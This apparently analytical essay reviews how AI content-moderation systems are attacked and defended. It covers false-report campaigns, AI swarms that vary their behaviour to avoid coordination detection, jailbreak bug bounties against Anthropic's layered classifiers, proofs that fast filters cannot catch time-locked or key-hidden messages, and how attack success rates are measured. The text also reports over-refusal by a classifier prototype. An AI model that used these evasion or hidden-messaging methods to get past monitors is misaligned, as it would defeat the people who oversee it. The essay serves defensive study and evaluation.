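The fine gives clients a reason to accept bad service and report it as good. But a client who keeps complaining despite the fine gains a reputation for honesty, which gives the provider a reason to stop cheating. A rational client will tolerate false reports only as long as they cost less than building that reputation. This limits the share of false reports once everyone has a stable strategy. Clients with a good alternative provider will tolerate less cheating.

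Hardly any of this applies to a campaign of false reporting. Jurca and Faltings assume that clients return, want good service, can tell good from bad with certainty, and lose money when they contradict the provider. Someone reporting a political opponent gains from the removal itself, may never deal with the target again, and can abandon the account afterwards. Jurca and Faltings treat buyers who simply want to destroy a provider's reputation as a separate problem, and offer only initial approximations of the worst damage. Their result does show that a platform trying to limit lying would need accounts worth keeping and a penalty for lying that exceeds the gain.

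### What cheap AI-run accounts would change

An attacker with 100 accounts under the two-thirds rule could file 1,000 false ratings after 2,000 honest ones. At a minute each, the honest ratings would take one person about 33 hours. A language model could produce them much faster and make each account behave slightly differently, but the attacker would still need to wait six months and obtain 100 phone numbers.

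Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a malicious swarm could use false reports to get legitimate opponents blacklisted. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. Platforms usually detect coordination by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but they argue that a swarm could avoid detection by varying its language and timing.

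The capabilities are plausible, but the article contains no measurement of a swarm defeating a reporting or voting system. Its main historical example gives reason to doubt that scale brings influence. In Russia's human-run 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Unlike propaganda, however, reports only have to get past a platform's threshold, so a swarm could get people suspended without persuading the public.

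### Giving reliable reporters more weight

X already uses a form of reporter reputation. Users can request a note on a post, and according to Miller and colleagues, the system considers how each requester's earlier requests turned out. Using reputation here is low-risk because a wrong request mostly wastes a note writer's time.

Goyal and colleagues propose using it in the votes too. Their version of the formula multiplies note quality by a weight for each rater:

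predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + (rater weight × note quality) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Raters get a high weight if their past ratings followed the quality of the notes, after the algorithm adjusted for each rater's generosity and viewpoint. In the real data, the lowest 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence, and the top 1% had about one and a half times the normal influence. Rewarding raters for predictable votes alone would have backfired, because committed partisans are the most predictable raters.

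With the weights, the coordinated attacks described above moved the targeted notes about 4% to 22% less. Measured as squared movement, the reduction was 8% to 39%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The smallest groups lost the least influence, probably because a rater with a long honest record can add ten false ratings without changing their average much. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that using reputation also creates a new target for manipulation.

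Newcomers are hard to weight under any such system because a few ratings reveal little about a person's reliability. In a test that estimated each person's reliability separately from two halves of their ratings, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Goyal and colleagues start everyone at normal weight, which is fair to honest newcomers but gives new fake accounts the same influence. Starting newcomers at a lower weight would hinder fake accounts but leave established users in control.

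Weighting reports by reputation can also penalise people for knowing something the majority doesn't. Members of a minority may recognise a coded insult that most reviewers miss, and each rejected report would then make their next one count for less. Goyal and colleagues found that the two political sides had almost the same average weight (0.98 and 1.01). That's reassuring about partisanship, but comparing two political sides can't show how the system treats a small linguistic or religious group.

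### Proving that a reporter is a person

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a unique person, ideally without revealing who that person is. It would limit fake-identity attacks because one person could no longer pose as many. But it can't stop real people from coordinating false reports, and Meta found that the Vietnamese network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts.

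Identity checks burden some people more than others. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Rules requiring real names can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting people verify their identity but post anonymously, with periodic checks to catch stolen accounts. A platform could also accept reports from anyone and require proof of identity only before a report counts towards an automatic penalty, so people without documents could still ask for help.

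### Europe's rule on misuse

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms must judge each case by the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the total, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intention. Small companies are generally exempt.

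The word "manifestly" is an important protection. Under the law's recitals, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. A report of a coded insult that a moderator rejects after some thought shouldn't qualify. Considering the share of unfounded notices as well as their number protects a charity that files hundreds of notices a month and gets a few badly wrong. These protections disappear if a platform automatically counts every rejected report as misuse. Someone who files 20 reports in a dialect that the guardian handles badly, and has 12 rejected, would then look like an abuser.

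The rule is much weaker against coordinated groups. If a thousand accounts each file one false notice, none of them does so "frequently", and an attacker who loses one account can continue with another. The rule also seems not to cover false reports that someone broke a community's own rules, because it applies to notices of illegal content and complaints about the platform's decisions. Platforms must publish how often they suspend people for unfounded notices, but that figure doesn't show how many people were penalised because of those notices.

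## Which defences help, what do they cost, and is there a limit?

Rules against false reporting do nothing about disguised posts. Limits on queries hinder probing but not poisoning, and checks on training data hinder poisoning but not probing. Some defences apply more widely because they change how the AI moderator reaches its decisions. An operator can train it on attacks, combine it with other models, give it whole conversations to judge, have it write out its reasoning, or send doubtful cases to people. All of these cost money, and most also cause delay or wrongful flags.

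### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacks to a guardian's training data. A classifier trained on thousands of misspelled insults is less likely to treat the next one as an unknown word. This can work very well on familiar attacks. For example, after Lu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on false rebuttals, rebuttals of the same kinds barely lowered the models' accuracy.

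Unfamiliar attacks are harder to defend against. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, in which researchers fine-tuned language models on attacks that had already succeeded. The protection didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Adding variety to the training data helped more. Separate classifiers generally caught more attacks, at the same rate of false alarms, when the researchers altered the training examples in more ways, including translation and paraphrase. That comparison used a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the training alone would work against people who adapt to it.

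Adversarial training can also increase wrongful flags. If disguises appear only in the violating examples, the guardian may learn to treat any odd spelling as a violation, including puns. The training data therefore need harmless examples with the same features. *AprielGuard* gives some idea of the trade-off. ServiceNow trained its guard model on attempts to manipulate AI systems. Across ten test sets, it detected 92% of such attempts and wrongly flagged 11% of other inputs, while Llama Guard 4 detected 48% and wrongly flagged 6%. Meta didn't design Llama Guard to detect manipulation, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the training.

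### When does a second filter help?

Suppose a filter misses 10% of violating posts, and the operator adds another that also misses 10%. The platform removes a post if either filter flags it, so the pair misses only the posts that both miss:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the two filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and the pair misses 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 5%. If they miss the same posts, the pair still misses 10%, and the operator pays for a second filter that catches nothing new. A less accurate filter can therefore be the better addition if its errors are independent of the first's. For example, one that misses 20% of posts would bring the total down to 2%.

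How often two models make the same error depends on the attack. The harmless pictures altered to trigger one guard model rarely triggered another, so a second model would expose most of those false alarms. A second model would help much less against the rewrites in EvoHarmBench, because those developed against one leading language model still got past another about half the time.

Using two filters can also increase wrongful flags. If each filter flags 1% of permitted posts, together they flag between 1% and 2%. The operator can avoid this increase by removing a post only when both filters flag it, but then a prohibited post gets through if either filter misses it. If their errors are independent, two filters that each miss 10% of prohibited posts would together miss 19%.

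A cascade uses a cheap filter to screen everything and a more expensive one to check only what the first flags. It has the same weakness, because the second filter never checks what the first missed. This arrangement saves money but doesn't catch more, so operators have to set the first filter to err towards flagging.

Layers also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing one filter, the attacker needs ten attempts on average. Two independent filters raise that to 100. But if the platform reveals which filter blocked a post, the attacker may be able to beat them one at a time in about 20 attempts, as long as changes made for one filter don't undo those made for the other.

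### Anthropic's layered classifiers

The best-documented layered defence protects a chatbot rather than a community. Anthropic built it to stop people from using Claude to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a chatbot's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it at any point. Both learned from examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

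To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report, and a language model compared the answers with those of a chatbot without safeguards. The test approximates an adaptive attack fairly well because participants knew how the system was built and could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had counted. Sharma and colleagues estimate, partly from self-reported hours, that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

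None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that the unguarded chatbot gave. The most successful participant got six fully detailed answers across all of their reports. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no public service could accept.

Sharma and colleagues then reran a random sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, was 14% when the chatbot had only its own safety training. It fell to 2% with the request classifier and to 0.5% with both classifiers, so the answer classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the request classifier. These results can't show whether the two classifiers' errors were independent, because they don't include the answer classifier on its own.

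A later version, covering only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions, so people with a legitimate interest in the subject were affected more. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the rate of below 5% doesn't show how well it resists adaptive attackers.

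The bounty also exposed a software error outside the classifiers, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Discord's wrongful bans also involved a failure in the step after content was flagged.

### Checking the whole exchange

A reply such as "Go on, she deserves it" is friendly under a post about buying someone a cake and threatening under a post about hitting someone. A classifier that sees only the reply can't tell the difference. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by having one classifier judge Claude's answer together with the request. It then reduces the computation needed, first with a cascade and then with a different kind of first-stage filter.

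The next table compares these systems with an updated form of the 2025 design. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded chatbot would give. Computing power is shown relative to the older design.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
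|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Check on the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in extra compute is the best-supported result. If the older design still added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1%.

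The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few flaws. If the final system were no more secure than the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Together, the three systems that check whole exchanges had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. This is reasonable evidence that checking whole exchanges improves security, but not that the final system is the most secure of the three. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between tests.

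No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either the cascade or the final system. But expert testers outside the bounty did find some for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. So when one group of testers fails to find a universal jailbreak, a more skilled or better equipped group might still find one.

The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the chatbot has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

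The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the scores from both. On stored attacks, this pair did better than two separate classifiers, and its scores were less correlated. The probe and the classifier use different information, so they are less likely to miss the same attack.

Much of this could carry over to a forum. A guardian could read a comment together with the thread above it, which would also help it catch insults split over several messages. But a chatbot company already runs a large model on every message and a forum may not, so a probe might save the forum much less. Refusal rates would probably be higher too, because few ordinary requests to a chatbot touch on weapons, whereas rules on harassment or advertising apply to much of everyday conversation. Longer inputs also let an attacker add more padding and false arguments.

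### Adding up evidence about an account

The context can include an account's earlier posts. Suppose 1% of an honest user's posts are borderline, compared with 30% of the supplement seller's. If four of an account's ten posts are borderline, the odds that it belongs to such a seller rise by a factor of about 100,000:

(0.30 ÷ 0.01)⁴ × (0.70 ÷ 0.99)⁶ ≈ 100,000

If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a seller, the odds are now about 10 to 1, even though none of the four posts would justify a penalty on its own.

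The calculation assumes that an honest user's borderline posts are unrelated accidents, which is often wrong. A nurse who writes about overdoses or a patient who keeps a treatment diary will produce many borderline posts for one innocent reason. An operator can use an account's record to decide which posts get a closer look, but shouldn't treat it as proof. An attacker can also start again with a new account.

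### Does written reasoning help?

Writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict could in principle make a guardian compare the post with the rule instead of responding to one familiar word, but it did not improve detection in tests of two models. On public safety tests, AprielGuard had an F1 score of 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, it caught 77% of unsafe cases without reasoning and 67% with it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 81% of manipulation attempts without reasoning and 69% with it, with a false-positive rate of 12% in both cases.

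These results come from two fairly small models on fixed tests, and larger models may use reasoning better. But reasoning hurt GPT-4o's detection of Chinese puns. In Anthropic's tests, the trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run than a larger Claude model that reasoned step by step.

Generating the reasoning also takes time on every post, and the verdict may vary from one run to the next. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by asking a model to grade how harmful a request is from 0 to 9, then averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 3, its written answer will sometimes be 8 and sometimes 3, but the weighted average is always 6. The model also grades how harmless the request is, and the software subtracts that grade from 9 and averages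 the result with the harmfulness score. A harmlessness grade of 2 becomes 7, so the final score in this example is 6.5.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method resists adaptive attacks with few false positives and little delay. They tested it on requests to chatbots, so it still needs testing on forum posts. A stable score would prevent forum users from getting a removed post through by resubmitting it unchanged.

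Written reasoning may still be worthwhile in appeals, where a moderator needs something to check. But the explanations can hide what really changed a decision, and paying for them on every post would be hard to justify.

### What people can review

An operator can set two thresholds. The platform removes posts that score above the upper one, allows those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers can spot many tricks, such as altered pictures, that mislead software. They help less when the rule is unclear, as it was for many of the shop listings in EVADE-Bench.

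Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to another model rather than to people, because people would take too long to review it. On a platform with 1,000,000 posts a day, 5.5% is 55,000 posts. At a minute each, reviewing them would take about 917 hours, or 115 people working eight-hour days. The final system refused only 0.05% of traffic, which would be 500 posts and about eight hours of work. Having people confirm the final decisions would therefore take far less work than having them act as the second filter. A forum's guardian would flag more than a weapons filter does, so both figures would be higher, but the gap would probably still be large.

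Reviewing only uncertain cases misses confident errors, such as those that false rebuttals caused in Qwen3-8B. Such a review would have caught the requests that got past Jev, but the attacks in that test were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the review could look for confident errors instead. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of confident decisions, although this leaves them less time for uncertain ones and makes people wait longer for an answer.

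### Moderation as a game

All of these defences change what attackers do next. Researchers have studied this as a game since at least 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues applied the idea to spam filters in *Adversarial Classification*. The operator chooses a rule and the attacker looks for the easiest change that gets a post past it, so the operator needs a rule that still works after the attacker has responded.

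The operator should give more weight to features that are expensive to change, even if the moderator then does slightly worse on old posts. Suppose 90% of last month's supplement advertisements contained the word "miracle" and 70% linked to a shop. The word is the better clue on those posts, but a seller can drop it without losing sales, which isn't true of the link. Once sellers have adapted, the link may still catch most of them even if the word catches none. The study of automated Twitter accounts found the same trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

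The game also suggests that an attacker will stop when each success costs more than it earns. If an attempt costs *c* and has a probability *p* of passing, each success costs *c* ÷ *p* on average. For example, a seller might pay 5 cents per attempt and earn $2 from every advertisement that stays up. When 5% of attempts pass, each success costs $1 and the seller makes a profit. If the guardian improves so that only 2% pass, each success costs $2.50 and the seller loses money, even though some advertisements still get through.

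This reasoning depends on knowing what attackers want and how much they spend. If a language model cuts the cost of an attempt to half a cent and one attempt in 50 succeeds, each success costs only 25 cents, and spam becomes profitable again even though the moderator hasn't changed. Requirements that software can't easily get around, such as waiting periods and phone numbers for new accounts, are more dependable. Someone obsessed with an ex-partner isn't seeking profit and may keep trying almost regardless of the expense.

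### Harmful text that no fast filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some filters must fail however well their developers train them. Its main result concerns a filter that checks requests to a chatbot, and relies on a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message that anyone can do quickly but that takes a long calculation to undo. The steps of the calculation must be done in order, so using more computers doesn't make it faster.

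Suppose opening a puzzle takes a minute. A chatbot that can spend a minute on a request can read the message inside, but a filter that has one second can't. The filter can't block all puzzles either, because in the proof they are hidden in the wording of innocent-looking requests, which a fast filter can't tell from ordinary ones.

The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is some chatbot, and some way of writing harmful requests to it, such that no filter much faster than the chatbot can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. It assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but haven't proved, and that the filter has no access to the chatbot's internals.

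A related theorem shows that, for some chatbot and some definition of harm, even an answer filter that runs for longer than the chatbot can't separate harmful answers from safe ones. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model.

Both theorems prove a limit on filtering for some chatbots, not for all. Ball and colleagues construct a chatbot for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it isn't evidence that any chatbot on the market has this weakness. The theorem about requests also doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the chatbot's internals, although that doesn't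 prove the probe is secure.

The result matters less on a social platform than it first appears to, because a post harms its readers when they understand it, and they don't run a minute-long calculation to work out what it means. If ordinary readers can understand a post, cryptography isn't hiding its meaning from the guardian, though the guardian may still lack the background knowledge to recognise it.

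Ball and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and the chatbot share a secret key, no practical filter works, even a slow one. Similarly, two people with a shared key could exchange messages inside ordinary-looking posts, and a guardian that had only the text couldn't detect them. The main theorem also points to a risk in using a small filter to remove planted instructions before a larger guardian reads a post, because the larger model may be able to interpret text that the small one can't.

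### What can moderation change if readers adapt?

In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) set aside the problem of detection. Their moderator can block, label or rewrite any message, but can't control how readers respond to what they receive. They call a policy robustly effective if no change in readers' behaviour can restore the outcome that would have occurred without moderation.

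Researchers have shown that a policy can be robustly effective only if it removes information, so that nobody can reconstruct the original message from what is left. Deleting someone's home address does this, for example. A reader who distrusts the moderator can ignore a label that calls a claim false and act on the claim, so labelling is not robustly effective.

The requirement is stricter when writers adapt too, because the moderator then has to remove the information in every form, including coded versions. Even then, readers can still find it on another platform. Removal also prevents any good use of the same information. In one of the paper's examples, the instructions for a bomb also explain how to make a harmless fertiliser, so no policy can robustly prevent people from learning to make the bomb without also preventing them from learning to make the fertiliser.

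Some people make the same claim whatever the facts are, so their posts carry no information about the facts. When such a person calls a vaccine unsafe, the moderator has no information to remove, and even deleting the post isn't robustly effective, since readers could still refuse the vaccine.

But a policy that isn't robustly effective may still do a lot of good. The definition covers every way readers might respond, and real readers don't always respond in the least helpful way. Kominers and Shapiro cite survey experiments in which people believed statements less after seeing them flagged as false, including people with relatively little trust in fact-checkers.

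They also describe the history of moderation policies on 13 large platforms. Most had rules on privacy, copyright and spam at or soon after launch. Fact-checking came later, and X and Meta have since ended or greatly reduced it. This fits the theory, but fact-checking is also expensive and politically contentious, so the history can't show that a lack of robustness caused its decline. Kominers is a research partner at a16z, a firm that invests in social media companies, which is relevant to reading the history but doesn't affect the proofs.

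The theory also treats rules about expression separately. If a community bans insults, the insult itself is the harm, and deleting it achieves the goal whatever readers do next. Enforcing such rules is much of a volunteer moderator's daily work. The theory sets no limit on how well this can be done, provided that the moderator can identify the insult, which evasion makes difficult.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

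The claim that no filter can be perfect is compatible with the claim that a filter only has to make attacks take a lot of resources. Which claim matters more depends on how many times an attacker needs to succeed.

Making attacks harder works well when the attacker needs many successes, as in the case of the seller or a complicated weapons project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and needs a detailed answer for all of them, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher, because this calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no retries or other sources. But it shows how a filter that fails on most single questions can still obstruct a long project.

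Even successful attacks can have drawbacks for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older classifiers affected Claude's accuracy on a difficult science test. It fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, so an attacker who got past the filter might receive much worse answers. The wide gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Similarly, heavily disguising an advert on a forum makes it less useful to the advertiser.

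Making attacks harder is a poor defence when a single success does most of the damage. If 50 people try to publish a woman's home address, each with different wording, and the guardian has a 95% chance of catching each post, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. The same problem applies to intimate images, credible threats, and false accusations that get someone banned the day before a vote.

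For these harms, the platform needs measures that still work after the filter has failed. It can hold posts from new accounts until someone has checked them, respond quickly when the victim reports a post, and then block further copies. A stricter filter would also catch more, but it can refuse many harmless posts, as did the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A high rate of wrongful flags across all posts would make the forum unusable, but an operator might accept that rate for posts that contain a street address, since few posts do and a reviewer can release the harmless ones within minutes.

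## Do test results tell us how deployed guardians will hold up?

Published attack success rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, but they don't give a reliable ranking of guardians because each study counted something different, as four results from the earlier sections show.

| Result | Rate | Counted out of | Attempts | What the attacker had |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Disguised Chinese posts that seven leading models let through | 80.3% | Final rewrites of violating posts | 12 rounds | Decisions and reasons |
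| Harmless pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged | 78.4% | Altered pictures, each paired with new requests | One per pairing | The model's weights |
| Gemini-2.5's accuracy lost to a false rebuttal | 48.5% | Its accuracy before the rebuttal | One note | The guardian's label |
| Prompts that got past Anthropic's two classifiers | 0.5% | A sample of prompts from a bug bounty | One replay each | A description of the system |

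The rates for disguised posts and altered pictures are almost equal, but they measure different errors. The first is for violations that got through, and the second is for innocent content that the guardian stopped. The 0.5% figure for Anthropic's system comes from replaying old prompts without revising them after each refusal, so it doesn't show that the system is 160 times as secure as the models that judged Chinese posts.

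### One set of results, six success rates

Even a single experiment can produce very different rates. Suppose a guardian catches 80 of 100 violating posts in their original form. Researchers then rewrite each of the 100 posts ten times, and the guardian lets through 150 of the 1,000 rewrites. Readers can still understand 90 of those 150.

| What the researchers count | Successes | Out of | Rate |
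|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts with at least one rewrite that passed | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The same, for posts the guardian had caught in their original form | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Posts with at least one passing rewrite that readers understood | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| All rewrites that passed | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| First rewrites that passed | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| All rewrites that passed and that readers understood | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |

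A team presenting a new attack could report 60%, and a company selling the guardian could report 9%. Both would be telling the truth.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in well-known research on chatbots. The "attack success rate" in such papers is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. One paper reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but its own attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the rival was judged on a single final answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each of 392 independent tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

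The researchers then sent 160 undisguised requests to an older chatbot 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best attack in an earlier study of that chatbot had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts alone may explain much of that attack's success.

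Some of the 160 requests shouldn't have counted as violations. Chouldechova and colleagues found that of the ten about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. A system that correctly answered those two would appear less secure. Deciding what counts as a violation is harder in community moderation because communities want different levels of strictness. *FlexGuard* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks fix the labels in advance, so they can't show how a guardian performs when an operator tightens or relaxes the policy.

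Many studies use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge's errors alone create a 14-point gap between two systems. Attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. For one system, it counts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the other, it counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%.

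Judge errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. An attack that generates many outputs and stops at the first one the judge accepts is especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistake. The paper recommends collecting several accepted outputs before counting a goal as achieved.

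### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test gives every guardian the same items. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) built one by merging 13 existing datasets of hate speech, ethical dilemmas, medical requests, attempts to manipulate chatbots and other material. The full collection has more than 166,000 prompts, and the test set has about 6,700. The researchers converted the original labels to "safe" or "unsafe" but didn't have people check that the datasets used those words the same way.

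GuardEval's developers used it to train their own guard model, GGuard. On prompts, GGuard's macro F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe items) was 0.832, compared with 0.641 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.614 for Llama Guard 3. GGuard had the advantage of training on the same collection of datasets used in the test, with the same converted labels.

WildGuard, another guard model, scored 0.889 on its own benchmark but 0.278 on GuardEval. Tossing a coin for each item would score at least 0.33 on average, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe items, so random guessing can't explain WildGuard's result. Its definition of "unsafe" may conflict with GuardEval's, or there may have been an error in converting its output. Some of GuardEval's labels are odd, such as "safe" for a request for Jeff Bezos's home address and "unsafe" for a request for a detailed plan to reconstruct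 the Taj Mahal.

People and software wrote GuardEval's attacks before the test, so unlike the attacks in an adaptive test, they don't change when a guardian blocks them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 language model defences they tested, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority of those defences were near zero.

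An adaptive test can therefore find weaknesses that a fixed one misses, but its result depends heavily on the attacker, as Jian and colleagues found when they changed the attacking model. A low attack success rate may mean that the guardian is strong or that the attacker stopped too soon. Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat, particularly with human attackers, who learn from the first round.

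Operators need both kinds of test. A fixed test is an easy way to check whether a new version has become worse at something the old one could do, and it can readily include permitted posts. It becomes less useful once developers start training on it. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a moderation model, describes a benchmark with fixed sets of standard violations and changing sets of recent and disguised ones. But it reports F1 on the fixed sets and a different score, where lower is better, on the changing sets, so readers can't subtract one from the other to find out how much the disguises reduce performance.

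### What the laboratory leaves out

Laboratory tests usually examine a model without the rest of the platform, which can make guardians look weaker than they are in use. A researcher loses nothing when the guardian blocks an attempt, while a spammer may lose an account that took months to prepare. A platform can also detect that an account is two days old or has posted the same link forty times.

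Readers can report a post that gets past the guardian, just as readers reported the original posts in EvoHarmBench. In an experiment, such a post is a complete success for the attacker, but on a platform it matters whether the report came after ten minutes or a month. For an advertisement, the number of people who saw it measures success better than whether it passed the first screening.

Tests can also make guardians look stronger than they are, because few researchers spend six months ageing accounts, bribe a moderator or hire a hundred people to file complaints. Anthropic's bug bounty was an unusually demanding test, but organised fraud may pay more than a bounty, and fraudsters have no deadline.

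Most experiments also test one kind of attack at a time, while real attackers can combine several. Suppose a guardian misses 10% of disguised posts in one study, and false appeals reverse 30% of its correct removals in another. If both rates held, a group that disguised its posts and appealed every removal would keep 37% of them up, made up of the 10% that the guardian missed and the 27% restored on appeal.

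The size and direction of the gap between laboratory and real-world results depend on the attacker. Laboratory rates probably overstate the risk from a lone supplement seller with one account and little patience, but they may well understate the risk from a network with aged accounts, money and a particular person it wants to silence.

### What Meta has disclosed

Platforms have the records that outsiders lack. Meta is the most prominent company now replacing human moderators with newer AI. In March, Meta (2026) announced the change in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, saying it would deploy the systems over the next few years, once each consistently outperformed Meta's current methods.

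According to the announcement, the systems in early tests caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Meta also describes an AI system that stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and profile edits. Each looked harmless on its own, and laboratory tests leave out this kind of evidence.

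Meta says AI is well suited to areas such as drug sales and scams, where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics". But it gives no figures for how well the systems performed after scammers changed tactics. The 80% fall in reports is encouraging, though it could be partly because users found impostors harder to recognise.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, says language models had taken over roughly half of the moderation requests that people used to handle at Meta. The company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's statement that its systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

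Meta made that statement to the Guardian, which published complaints from anonymous employees on 25 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the employees said that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. They also said that the AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision.

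Both accounts could be accurate. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes still rises once it makes over about 15% more decisions than people did. The average error rate can also fall while the rate for some groups rises. Suppose 90% of decisions concern English posts and the error rate starts out the same in every language. If errors fall by 20% in English and rise by 50% in other languages, the average still falls by 13%.

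These figures are invented, and Meta hasn't released the real ones. Infobae notes that the 13% and 10% come from internal tests that haven't been independently checked, and that the accounts it consulted don't describe the method, the languages covered or what counted as a mistake.

The outside counts have problems too. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 657 incidents across all platforms in the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta and compares them with 210 on Meta in all of 2025. Infobae's breakdown attributes only 514 to Meta. Even 514 would be a large rise, but more people may have known where to report an incident, and the count doesn't establish that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

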